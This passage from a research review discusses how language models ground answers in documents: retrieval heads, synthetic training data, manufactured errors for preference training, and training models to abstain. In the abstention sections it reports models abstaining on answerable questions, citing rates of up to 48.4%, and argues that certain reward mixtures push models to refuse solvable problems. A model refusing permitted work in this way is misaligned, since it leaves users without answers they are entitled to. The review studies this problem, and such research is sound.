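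Wu and colleagues then masked these heads, removing their contribution to the output. In one test, the needle was that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With its retrieval heads masked, the model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead. With only some of them masked, its answer included the sandwich but not the park. Masking 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's needle score to below 50, while masking random heads lowered it much less. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered F1 by up to 23.1%. It made little difference when the model answered directly from memory.

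Models need retrieval heads to retrieve information from the input, and they start hallucinating when those heads are masked. This doesn't prove that ordinary hallucinations come from failures of these heads, but results on the needle test fit that explanation. When unmasked models hallucinated on that test, their retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token of the input, which carries little meaning. Summaries are a harder case because they rarely copy word for word. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score used to identify retrieval heads can miss heads that help a model paraphrase.

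### The heads that synthetic and real data recruit

Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, compared synthetic and real training data on three tasks with contexts of 32,000 tokens:

- **MDQA.** The model answers a question from many passages, only one of which contains the answer.
- **MuSiQue.** The model connects three facts from different passages.
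- **SummHay Citation.** The model reads ten documents and a statement, then names the two documents that support it, often in different words.

For each task, they built four synthetic versions that varied in two ways. The facts to find were either realistic or simplified, for example by replacing real names with four-character codes. The surrounding text was either varied or filler such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue." A fifth version had no natural language. For MDQA, it was a list of dictionaries in which the model looked up a number. The table shows Llama 3 8B's F1 score on the real task after each kind of training.

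| Training data | MDQA | MuSiQue | SummHay Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Realistic facts, varied text | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Realistic facts, filler | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Simplified facts, varied text | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Simplified facts, filler | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Symbols only | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Real data | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Every synthetic version helped on MuSiQue and SummHay Citation. On MDQA, the best one raised the score by only 0.04. The most realistic one made the model considerably worse on MDQA, so realism is evidently a poor predictor of which data will transfer.

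Zhao and colleagues counted every attention head with a retrieval score above zero, and for SummHay Citation, every head that attended to the supporting text. Training on real MuSiQue data produced 129 such heads, and training on the synthetic versions produced 67 to 112. Most of the heads from each synthetic version (76% to 87%) were also among the 129, but each version produced only 45% to 67% of those 129.

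They then checked whether models that covered more of the real set also did better on the real task. They measured this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Their figures appear to include the model trained on all the real data, which shares 100% of its heads with itself and has the best score. The last column gives the correlation recalculated without that model.

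| Task | Correlation as published | Without the real-data model |
|---|---|---|
| MDQA | 0.22 | −0.12 |
| MuSiQue | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| SummHay Citation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correlation on SummHay Citation is strong, but it comes from only five models. There is no relationship on MDQA. Mistral 7B's published correlations were lower on all three tasks, at 0.16, 0.40 and 0.82. Zhao and colleagues also compared how high each head scored, not just whether it scored above zero, and report a closer relationship with performance. Even by this measure, models with similar heads often performed quite differently.

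Real tasks also differ from each other in the heads they use. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of scores, MDQA and MuSiQue had a similarity of 0.84 in Llama 3. The similarity between MDQA's heads and those that attend to supporting text in SummHay Citation was only 0.15, though the two sets of scores were calculated somewhat differently. Summarising a meeting is probably more like finding support for a paraphrased statement than copying an answer. Since the names retrieval task rewards exact copying, it may train heads that are less relevant to summarising.

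### Moving head outputs between models

Overlap between the heads used for synthetic and real tasks is only a correlation. To test for a causal effect, Zhao and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model trained on real data and a model trained on synthetic data on the same prompt, then replaced the outputs of some heads in the synthetic-data model with those from the real-data model. They patched heads that both models used, heads that only the real-data model used, or the same number of random heads.

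The result was clearest for the model trained on dictionaries of numbers, where patching 71 shared heads raised the MDQA score from 0.48 to 0.73. Patching random heads raised it only to 0.50, and patching heads found only with real data lowered it to 0.43. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic data can engage the right heads without teaching the model to use them as well as training on real data does. They suggest that earlier parts of the model may pass these heads different information after synthetic training.

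Other results were less consistent. Patching shared heads gave the highest score of the three options in 11 of 17 tests on Llama 3. In one of the exceptions, on MDQA, patching random heads raised the score from 0.41 to 0.70, while patching shared heads raised it only to 0.51.

The conclusion also depends on which weights were trained. In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained only the attention heads, so all the learning had to happen there. When they trained other components too, patching the shared heads no longer had an advantage. It worked best in six settings, compared with seven for patching the heads found only with real data. On MDQA, it now lowered the dictionary-trained model's score from 0.46 to 0.33. This matters for SynTra, which trained either all the weights or a few input vectors, never the attention heads alone.

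The interventions are good evidence that the outputs of these heads affect answers on real tasks, but they don't show that synthetic data transfers because training changes the shared heads. Zhao and colleagues don't report a more direct test, which would be to freeze those heads during synthetic training and check whether the improvement on the real task disappears.

### Conflicting results on number look-ups

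Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024) introduced the dictionary task in *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks* and found that training on it worked better than training on real data for multi-document question answering (MDQA). Each prompt lists 85 dictionaries of random integers and asks for the value of one key and the dictionary that contains it. They trained Mistral 7B on 350 of these prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo already got about 99% of them right, so they trained it on 150 harder ones in which each key was a group of numbers in shuffled order.

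Both models then retrieved answers more accurately from real passages. GPT-3.5 Turbo had been weakest when the answer was in the middle of the context, and its accuracy with the answer in the tenth of 20 documents rose by 10.5%. Training on about the same number of tokens from MDQA itself helped less. Including an answer template in the training prompts helped further. With the template, the loss came mostly from the numbers rather than the wording around them, which removes one source of spurious attributes.

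Zhao and colleagues used the same task, and one of their two models was the same version of Mistral. They got the opposite result, with F1 scores of 0.16 after dictionary training and 0.64 after training on real data.

| | Xiong and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Context length | About 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| Synthetic training prompts | 350 for Mistral | About 1,260 |
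| Passages without the answer | Irrelevant to the question | Fetched by a search model |
| Answers in the real training data | Full sentences written by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Short answers |
| Scoring | Correct if the answer appears anywhere | F1, which penalises extra words |

Zhao and colleagues suggest two explanations, the longer contexts and the larger number of training examples. Context length alone is an unlikely explanation, because Xiong and colleagues also trained a later version of Mistral on prompts of up to 24,000 tokens and found a clear improvement on MDQA with 120 documents. But they didn't compare this with training on real data.

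The passages that don't contain the answer may matter more. Xiong and colleagues ran a second version of MDQA in which these passages came from a search system and were related to the question, and training on the dictionary task brought no significant improvement. Looking up a number requires only an exact match to the key, so it gives a model little practice at rejecting a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't contain the answer. Scoring may also explain some of the gap, since training on short answers teaches a model the form that scores well on F1. Nobody seems to have varied these conditions one at a time.

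Xiong and colleagues also claim that other long-context training data can encourage hallucination, while theirs doesn't. They base this on Mistral's accuracy on two sets of general-knowledge questions. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Training data | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries of numbers | +0.11 | +0.37 |
| IN2 (long-context questions) | −2.19 | −1.81 |
| MultidocQA (questions on several documents) | −2.43 | −2.91 |
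| Needle in a haystack | −6.33 | −6.73 |

Their number task clearly lowered scores less than the other datasets did, but the benchmarks test what a model knows, so none of the results measures whether it stays within a document. A lower score could mean more factual errors, more refusals or answers in an unexpected format. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the other datasets cause hallucination because they contain facts. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the needle data, another simple retrieval task, lowered scores the most.

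### Finding the right passage and embellishing it

All these experiments measure whether a model finds the right answer. A summary can draw on the right passage and still include something that isn't in it, such as the invented decision to move to Harbour Street.

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of hallucinations in Llama 2 7B, using responses that people had checked against retrieved documents. For each attention head, they measured how closely the meaning of what the model wrote matched the text the head was attending to. The match was closer in faithful responses than in hallucinated ones for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. The heads most strongly associated with hallucination tended to be ones that copy information. These heads had usually attended to the right text, but the model lost the information later. Feed-forward networks in the later layers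 also added more memorised knowledge when the model hallucinated.

Sun and colleagues then disturbed the copying heads and amplified those feed-forward networks. Each change made faithful responses less likely, and had a larger effect than the same change elsewhere in the model. They also report that strengthening the heads and weakening the feed-forward networks made Llama models more truthful. If this account is right, training has to improve a model's ability to find text and also stop memorised knowledge from replacing what the model finds. In CANOE's counterfactual questions, the text conflicts with memorised knowledge, but the names retrieval task has no such conflict because its names are random.

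More direct evidence on summaries comes from Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*. They ran a model alongside a copy with its retrieval heads masked and favoured words that the normal model found more likely than the masked one did:

log p_new = (1 + α) log p_normal − α log p_masked + constant

Suppose the normal model gives "June" 60% and "July" 40%, while the masked one gives them 30% and 70%. With α = 1, the probability of "June" rises to 84%. On news summaries, this method raised Llama 3 8B's score on an automatic measure of factual consistency from 47.6 to 66.1. But an older method that compares the model's predictions with and without the document reached 67.2. The improvement may therefore come from penalising whatever the model would write without reading the source, and masking retrieval heads is only one way to identify that text.

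Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used the same contrast as training data for DPO, with the normal model's responses preferred and the masked model's rejected. As a control, they masked the same number of other heads. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's scores on three tasks with 128,000-token contexts.

| Task | Before | Retrieval heads masked | Other heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
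| Writing with citations | 3.1 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Ranking passages by relevance | 13.7 | 18.2 | 11.4 |
| Summarising | 27.8 | 33.5 | 34.6 |

Retrieval heads mattered when the model had to identify particular passages. Summaries improved at least as much when the rejected answers came from a model with other heads masked instead of retrieval heads, so that gain can't be attributed to retrieval heads.

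This fits a distinction in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026). When translation systems hallucinate, they mostly ignore the source, and this shows up in their attention. Summarisers often attend to the right words but infer more than the text supports, so attention only partly works as a warning sign for them. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) nonetheless uses attention to score how well each sentence of a clinical summary is grounded, and treats a low score as a sign of possible hallucination. This could catch a diagnosis with no basis in the source, but it could miss a note that says a patient takes aspirin daily when the patient only asked about it, because the model may well have attended to the right sentence.

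## Training on manufactured errors in realistic documents

The names task and the number look-ups use artificial documents and let the model make its own mistakes. A trainer can instead use a realistic document and manufacture the mistake. For the meeting with Ana and Ben, the trainer could pair the faithful summary "The lease ends in June" with the altered one "The lease ends in May", then use DPO to train the model to prefer the faithful one.

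The training inputs look much like the documents the model will be used on, so the improvement doesn't have to generalize as far. But no rule can guarantee that the labels are right. A summary labeled faithful may contain an unsupported detail, and one altered to add an error may still be accurate.

### Ways to manufacture an error

The simplest way to manufacture an error is to change a detail in a good answer. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Detection to Diagnosis* with answers based on Wikipedia articles; their example changes a red rose to a pink one. They also deleted supporting details from the source text, which leaves the answer unchanged but ungrounded. For example, the answer "The lease ends in June" becomes a grounding error if the remark supporting it is deleted from the transcript.

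Liu and colleagues also replaced exact figures in summaries with vague ones, such as "3,900 people" with "nearly 4,000", and regarded the result as not strictly faithful, though many readers would accept that paraphrase. To make the labels more reliable, they combined the verdicts of four models, including GPT-4.1. These models only have to judge each example once, before training starts.

### How SCOPE produces unfaithful answers

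Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, let a model write the bad answers. They first fine-tune it on half of a dataset of documents and reference answers, which people usually wrote. For each document in the other half, two models then write an answer together. One is the fine-tuned model, which sees the document. The other is the original model, which sees only the answer so far. The probability of the next token is

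p = (1 − α) × p_tuned + α × p_blind

where α sets how often the model that can't see the document chooses. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "June" a probability of 90% and the blind one gives it 10%. With α = 0.5, the mixture gives it 50%. DPO then trains the fine-tuned model to prefer the reference answer to the mixed one.

In one example, a table row lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina, in office from December 1874. With α = 0.1, the mixture gets this right but adds that he was the first governor elected by popular vote. In the output with α = 0.5, he is the seventh governor, took office in 1974 and also served in Congress. With α = 0.8, the output is about a Japanese astronomer.

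Subtle errors like the one at 0.1 made poor training data, even though they seem most like what a good model would invent. When the two answers are nearly the same, DPO can't easily make one less likely without making the other less likely too, and the trained model began to repeat itself. At high values, the bad answers were so easy to recognise that the model learned little. Duong and colleagues got the best results between 0.4 and 0.6, where the errors are fairly crude. A manufactured error therefore doesn't have to look natural to be useful, at least with DPO.

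### Results on SCOPE's own tasks

The table compares SCOPE with ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset, using Llama 2 7B. AlignScore automatically measures how well the source supports a summary. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the reference summary.

| Summaries of | AlignScore, ordinary | AlignScore, SCOPE | ROUGE-L, ordinary | ROUGE-L, SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger chats (SAMSum) | 80.7 | 83.7 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
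| News articles (XSum) | 56.3 | 65.1 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| Medical studies (PubMed) | 46.9 | 58.2 | 24.6 | 24.0 |

SCOPE also improved most scores on four datasets where the model describes or answers questions about structured data. Five annotators compared 125 pairs of table descriptions for faithfulness. They preferred SCOPE's description 50 times and the ordinary model's 19 times, and called the rest ties. Ties included pairs in which both descriptions had errors, so the test doesn't show how often SCOPE's were entirely faithful.

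On XSum, part of the gain comes from copying. Duong and colleagues note that SCOPE's summaries tend to quote the article directly. This fits the large drop in ROUGE-L, since XSum's reference summaries are worded very differently from the articles.

The XSum gain also starts from a low baseline. Duong and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and it scored 84.7 on XSum, far above both models trained on XSum. Its summaries overlapped much less with the references, so it was writing in a different style. Still, the gap suggests that many of XSum's reference summaries contain details the article doesn't support, and that fine-tuning on them teaches a model to add such details. SCOPE may therefore mostly repair damage from its own first stage, while its second stage still treats those references as the faithful answers. Applying SCOPE to the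 Alpaca model raised its score by only 1.9 points, to 86.6.

### SCOPE on tasks it was not trained for

Si and colleagues trained two instruction-following models with SCOPE on XSum, then tested them using the same tasks and measures as for CANOE. Accuracy, unlike exact match, allows other words around the right answer.

| Task | Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | Faithfulness | 64.2 → 70.3 | 63.4 → 68.3 |
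| Simplified texts (WikiLarge) | Faithfulness | 77.1 → 80.3 | 57.8 → 72.0 |
| Long answers from a passage (CLAPNQ) | Faithfulness | 58.5 → 59.8 | 61.2 → 63.2 |
| Questions about retrieved passages (FollowRAG) | Accuracy | 44.8 → 46.2 | 45.3 → 46.0 |
| Counterfactual questions (ConFiQA) | Exact match | 49.2 → 35.7 | 52.5 → 39.3 |
| Counterfactual questions (ConFiQA) | Accuracy | 58.2 → 64.6 | 61.0 → 47.9 |

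On counterfactual questions, Llama's exact match fell by 13.5 points while its accuracy rose by 6.4. The difference between the two measures is the share of responses that contain the right answer along with other words. That share grew from 9.0% to 28.9%, so the model had mainly become wordier, as one might expect after training on full-sentence summaries. The drop in exact match is therefore not evidence that Llama relied less on the passage.

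The rise in accuracy is weak evidence that the model relied more on the passage. A longer response is more likely to contain the expected string, and a response that gives both the passage's answer and the one the model remembered still counts as correct. Reading a sample of the responses would settle this, but Si and colleagues don't report doing so.

Qwen's scores on both measures fell by about 13 points, while the share of right answers with extra words stayed at about 8.5%. Wordiness can't explain the drop, so the model did get more of these questions wrong. The same training on the same articles had opposite effects on the two models' accuracy.

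Transfer to other long outputs looks better, since all four scores rose outside XSum and the short questions. But the changes on CLAPNQ are smaller than one standard error, and Qwen's large gain on simplified texts started from the unusually low score discussed earlier. The clearest gains were on tasks where the model rewrites a whole text, as it does when summarising.

None of these changes can be credited to the manufactured errors alone, because SCOPE's first stage, ordinary fine-tuning on XSum, could by itself make answers longer or change how a model treats a passage. Si and colleagues don't include a model that went through only this stage.

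### A test on computer code

Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, studied code completion, where a model fills a gap in a program using the code before and after it. Calling a function that doesn't exist in the project is something like a grounding error. The researchers collected about 400,000 gaps from public code, along with the developers' real completions, and had three OpenAI models write plausible but wrong completions, each containing an invented method, parameter, variable or import.

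The main training run used only the real completions. The manufactured errors were used only in comparison runs with DPO and ORPO, a preference method that also trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. The table gives exact-match scores for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Delulu is a hallucination benchmark from the same research group, based on the same four types of error.

| Test | Size | Untrained | Real completions only | ORPO | DPO |
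|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delulu | 3B | 45.9 | 58.7 | 59.7 | 13.3 |
| Delulu | 7B | 42.9 | 61.7 | 62.4 | 24.2 |
| Real code additions | 3B | 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Real code additions | 7B | 0.2 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Multi-line Python gaps | 3B | 27.1 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 19.5 |
| Multi-line Python gaps | 7B | 16.1 | 22.9 | 23.7 | 3.4 |

Adding the manufactured errors through ORPO raised the Delulu score by a point or less. Most of the gain therefore came from training on real code, and some of it came from learning when to stop generating. When Erfanian and colleagues cut every output to the same number of lines as the developer's code, the 7B model's gain fell from 18.8 points to 13.0 and the 3B model's from 12.8 to 7.2.

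They argue that the errors can also help indirectly, because they can be used to find gaps where a wrong answer is hard to spot. In a test with 5,000 examples per group, training on the hardest gaps gave a Delulu score of 37.7, compared with 32.7 for the easiest. But both scores are below the untrained model's, so the harder examples only did less harm.

DPO made both models far worse on Delulu. Erfanian and colleagues attribute this to outputs that run past the end of the gap, but trimming those outputs to length raised the 7B model's score only from 24.2 to 25.8. SCOPE's results suggest that DPO may also have made correct completions less likely, since a wrong completion in Delulu often differs from the right one by a single name. Erfanian and colleagues don't report the probabilities that would show whether this happened.

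The scores on real additions rose from almost nothing but remain far below those on Delulu. Erfanian and colleagues explain that many real additions are longer insertions, outside the four error types, and that an exact match requires the same names the developer chose. The completions did get closer to the developers' code, with the 7B model's average similarity rising from 0.14 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a completion can differ from the developer's without inventing anything, so these scores don't measure how often the models hallucinate on real edits. The gap between 61.7 and 4.2 reflects the difficulty of the two tests more than the difference between artificial and natural errors.

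The 3B model's decline on multi-line gaps looks like a familiar side effect of training on short completions. Almost all of them were about one line long, and Erfanian and colleagues think the small model learned to keep every completion short. They recommend the method only for models with at least 7 billion parameters. But size may not be a reliable safeguard, because StarCoder2-7B's score on this test also fell from 24.6 to 18.6, though the difference is only seven answers out of 118.

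### Whether manufactured errors resemble natural ones

Manufactured errors reflect the procedure that made them, so *Mycelium* (2026), a survey of hallucination detection research, separates benchmarks that use them from benchmarks of errors that models made unprompted. It warns that good performance on manufactured errors may not carry over to natural ones. Researchers still use manufactured errors because natural ones are hard to collect. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) defends the practice for this reason but concedes that it may not reproduce the natural distribution of errors.

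In machine translation, manufactured errors can differ from real ones. One early method corrupted good sentences and had a language model repair them, which produced fluent text with the wrong meaning. According to *Fact over Fiction* (2026), Guerreiro and colleagues objected in 2023 that real translation hallucinations are fundamentally different. They described outputs that get stuck repeating themselves and others that are partly or wholly detached from the source. A detector trained only on subtle changes of meaning would have had no examples of either kind to learn from.

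Detectors provide the most direct tests, because researchers can train them on manufactured errors and count how many natural ones they catch. *HalluPeer* (2026) did this for false statements in scientific peer reviews. Annotators found 20 hallucinations among 1,161 real reviews, and the best-performing detector reported caught all of them. It also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without one, or about 250, so only about one flag in 14 was correct. That might be acceptable if a person checks each flag, but using the flags as a training signal would mostly penalize faithful text.

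In *HalluGen* (2025), a detector of flaws in restored images showed a similar loss of precision. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.95 and 0.76 on two types of manufactured error but 0.63 on real outputs.

Tests on new kinds of manufactured error are less informative. In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024), detectors generalised to errors from other generators, with other patterns and in other tasks. This makes it less likely that they had only learned one generator's writing style, but errors written on request may still share features that natural ones lack. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends always testing a detector on a different dataset from the one used to train or tune it, and the same advice applies to training a writer.

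Training on manufactured errors may fail even when they closely match the model's own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) measured how often artificial errors reproduced a model's own mistakes token for token. The training data contained about 100,000 incorrect steps, and the procedure that created them could produce nearly every mistake the model made by itself, often with high probability. Models trained on these errors still did not learn to correct themselves. Self-correction is a different skill from writing a faithful summary, but the result weakens the assumption that sufficiently realistic manufactured errors would work.

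## Synthetic training for missing answers and unknown facts

The names task and CANOE train a model on contexts that always contain the answer, but real requests don't always include it. A user might ask for the rent on the Harbour Street building when nobody at the meeting gave a figure. The model should then abstain, and any figure it supplies is a grounding error. Or the user might provide no document, so the model has to answer from memory and risks a factual error.

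### How reinforcement learning discourages abstention

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, including abstaining. Even a wild guess is sometimes right, so training favours guessing.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the effect of reinforcement finetuning on four open models trained on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On UMWP, a human-labelled set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models abstained 1% of the time or less after training.

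To reverse this, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini turn solvable problems into unanswerable ones. It could delete a condition or make it vague, add an impossible one, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question. It could leave a problem unchanged if any edit would look obvious. For the unanswerable problems, the reward was 1 for abstaining and 0 for any answer.

In one of the original problems, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The altered version no longer says where the list starts. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered that 37 was erased. A model also trained on altered problems abstained, on the grounds that infinitely many lists would fit. Only four answers are possible (7, 21, 37 and 40), so the model was right to abstain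 but gave a false reason.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and judged about 87% to be correct. Training may therefore have rewarded the wrong behavior on up to about 13% of the altered problems, for example by rewarding abstention when a problem still had an answer.

Each cell of the table compares ordinary training with training in which altered problems replaced 10% of the data. The first three columns give the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and the last gives its average accuracy on five sets of solvable maths problems.

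| Model | Altered problems | Word problems (UMWP) | Factual questions (SelfAware) | Solvable maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 52.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 53.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 33.8 → 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 49.4 → 47.2 |

The three larger models learned to abstain on most of the unanswerable problems. The smallest needed a 30% share of altered problems to reach about 90%. The models also improved on UMWP, whose problems o3-mini didn't write, so they can't have relied only on traces of o3-mini's editing.

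The cost was two to four points of accuracy on solvable problems. Shi and colleagues don't report how much of this came from abstaining and how much from wrong answers, but the reward gives a reason to expect unnecessary abstention. Let u be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and c its chance of solving the problem if an answer exists. Answering earns (1 − u)c on average and abstaining earns u, so abstaining pays whenever

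c < u / (1 − u)

With a 10% mixture, a model that can't tell the two kinds of problem apart should abstain whenever c is below about 11%. With a 50% mixture, it should always abstain. Accuracy did fall further with more altered problems. It dropped from 55% with none to about 45% with a 50% mixture for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy stayed roughly steady.

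It is harder to judge whether the abstention carried over beyond maths. Shi and colleagues used 1,032 questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located. All of them are unanswerable, so a model that refused every factual question would score 100%. They take the high scores as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but they didn't test whether the models still answered ordinary factual questions.

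### Documents that lack the answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, some of them about documents. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They often wrote in their reasoning that information was missing but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent that a problem has no solution but do not state this. If that is right, training only has to change how a model uses information it already has, which may be why a 10% share had such a large effect.

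Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models with a public checkpoint after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced abstention on questions whose context lacked a key detail, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause of lower abstention. A system message describing when to abstain helped and caused little unnecessary abstention. The study's models are from the generation of GPT-4o and o1. The judge that identified abstentions agreed with people 88% of the time.

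FaithEval, whose counterfactual questions Si and colleagues used to test CANOE, also has 2,400 questions about relevant passages that lack the answer. One example, described in *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual training, is whether more people drove alone or carpooled in 2009. The passage gives the number who drove alone in 2009, but gives the number who carpooled only for 2015. According to *HalluLens* (2025), models often answered such questions too confidently.

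Testing a model only on unanswerable questions can't show whether it abstains too much. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore asked each question twice, once with a passage containing the answer and once with a minimally edited version that lacked it. They tested 39 open models on 3,344 such pairs. The table gives the average error rates for some of these models.

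| Model | Answered without evidence (%) | Abstained despite evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.9 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | 56.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.1 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 17.3 | 8.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2 | 48.4 |

Most of the models answered too readily. Letting a Qwen model think before answering increased unsupported answers in 10 of 12 comparisons; Qwen3.5-9B was the clear exception. This result extends Kirichenko and colleagues' finding to newer models and to questions about documents, although each comparison is between two modes of the same model, not between a model before and after training.

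Zhang and colleagues then used GRPO to train four models to answer when the passage allowed it and abstain otherwise. The source of the examples made a large difference. In some runs, all the answerable examples came from one dataset and all the unanswerable ones from another. The next table shows the error rates for Llama 3.1 8B, with multi-step questions from one dataset and one-step questions from the other.

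| Training data | Multi-step: answered without evidence | Multi-step: abstained despite evidence | One-step: answered without evidence | One-step: abstained despite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Answerable multi-step, unanswerable one-step | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Answerable one-step, unanswerable multi-step | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Both passages for every question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

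In the two mismatched runs, the model mostly learned to identify which dataset a question came from. This is a spurious attribute, like the missing line breaks in SynTra, but here it determined the whole answer. When training paired every question with both passages, the dataset no longer predicted the answer, and unsupported answers fell sharply, though the model abstained slightly more often.

The improvement carried over to ConFiQA, which wasn't in the training data. With its true passages, unsupported answers fell from 45.9% to 11.0%, while unnecessary abstentions rose from 3.8% to 9.1%. However, Zhang and colleagues built the training and test pairs in the same way, so a model could partly have learned to detect edited passages. Testing on questions that real documents don't answer would help check for this.

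### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Training a model to answer questions without a document can itself teach it to make up facts. If the model has never learned when a certain John Estes was born, fine-tuning it to answer "1987" may teach it to produce a plausible year for any unfamiliar name.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S and questions about facts from Wikidata. They counted a fact as unfamiliar if the model never gave the right answer in repeated attempts, then varied the share of such facts in the training data. The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and as it learned them it got worse at other questions. A simple equation fits the results well:

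accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

In this equation, k is the share of the training data made up of familiar facts that the model now answers correctly, and u is the corresponding share for unfamiliar facts. If half the data is unfamiliar, the equation predicts an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned only the familiar half and 36.4% when it has learned both halves.

The damage was greatest when all the training facts were unfamiliar. After 50 passes through the data, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had reliably got right before fine-tuning. Stopping training early kept the figure at 95.6%. Removing unfamiliar facts from mixed data also prevented most of the harm.

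Later studies disagree about the mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes one mechanism, in which models answered unknown questions by imitating the answers they had learned for unfamiliar examples. In another mechanism, newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) attribute hallucinations after fine-tuning to interference between similar facts. When they taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, along with many similar facts, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. There was almost no forgetting when they used codes like "Loc_fcfb42" instead of city-like names, even with a million new facts. Synthetic facts may therefore be safest when their names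 resemble nothing real. The names retrieval task probably carries less of this risk, despite its realistic names, because every list is in the prompt and the model has nothing to memorise.

Kaplan and colleagues also reproduced the original effect, with accuracy on facts the model had known falling by about 15 points. When they penalised the model for departing from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself, the drop shrank to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. The penalty uses the same idea as SynTra's reference loss. The benefit was smaller on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, where accuracy on known facts fell by 2.6 points with standard fine-tuning and rose by 3.1 points with the penalty.

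### Learning the facts first

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, use invented facts without teaching the model to invent. Their method, Prereq-Tune, relies on LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. It has two training stages:

1. One set of added weights learns the facts needed for the task, such as the birth year and birthplace of a fictitious person called Avery Linwood.
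2. With those weights fixed, a second set learns the task itself, such as writing Linwood's biography.

The model already has the facts in the second stage, so it doesn't have to guess them. Liu and colleagues then remove the first set of weights. They hope the second set has learned to write from whatever facts are stored in the model, and will do the same when the model writes about real people.

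For long answers, they strengthened this by training several sets of fact weights on the same person. One set might contain only Linwood's birth year and another only the birthplace, and the correct biography changes to match. The model therefore has to use the facts in the current set, because memorising one biography would give wrong answers for the others. This works only with fictitious people, since the model might have learned a real person's birthplace in its original training.

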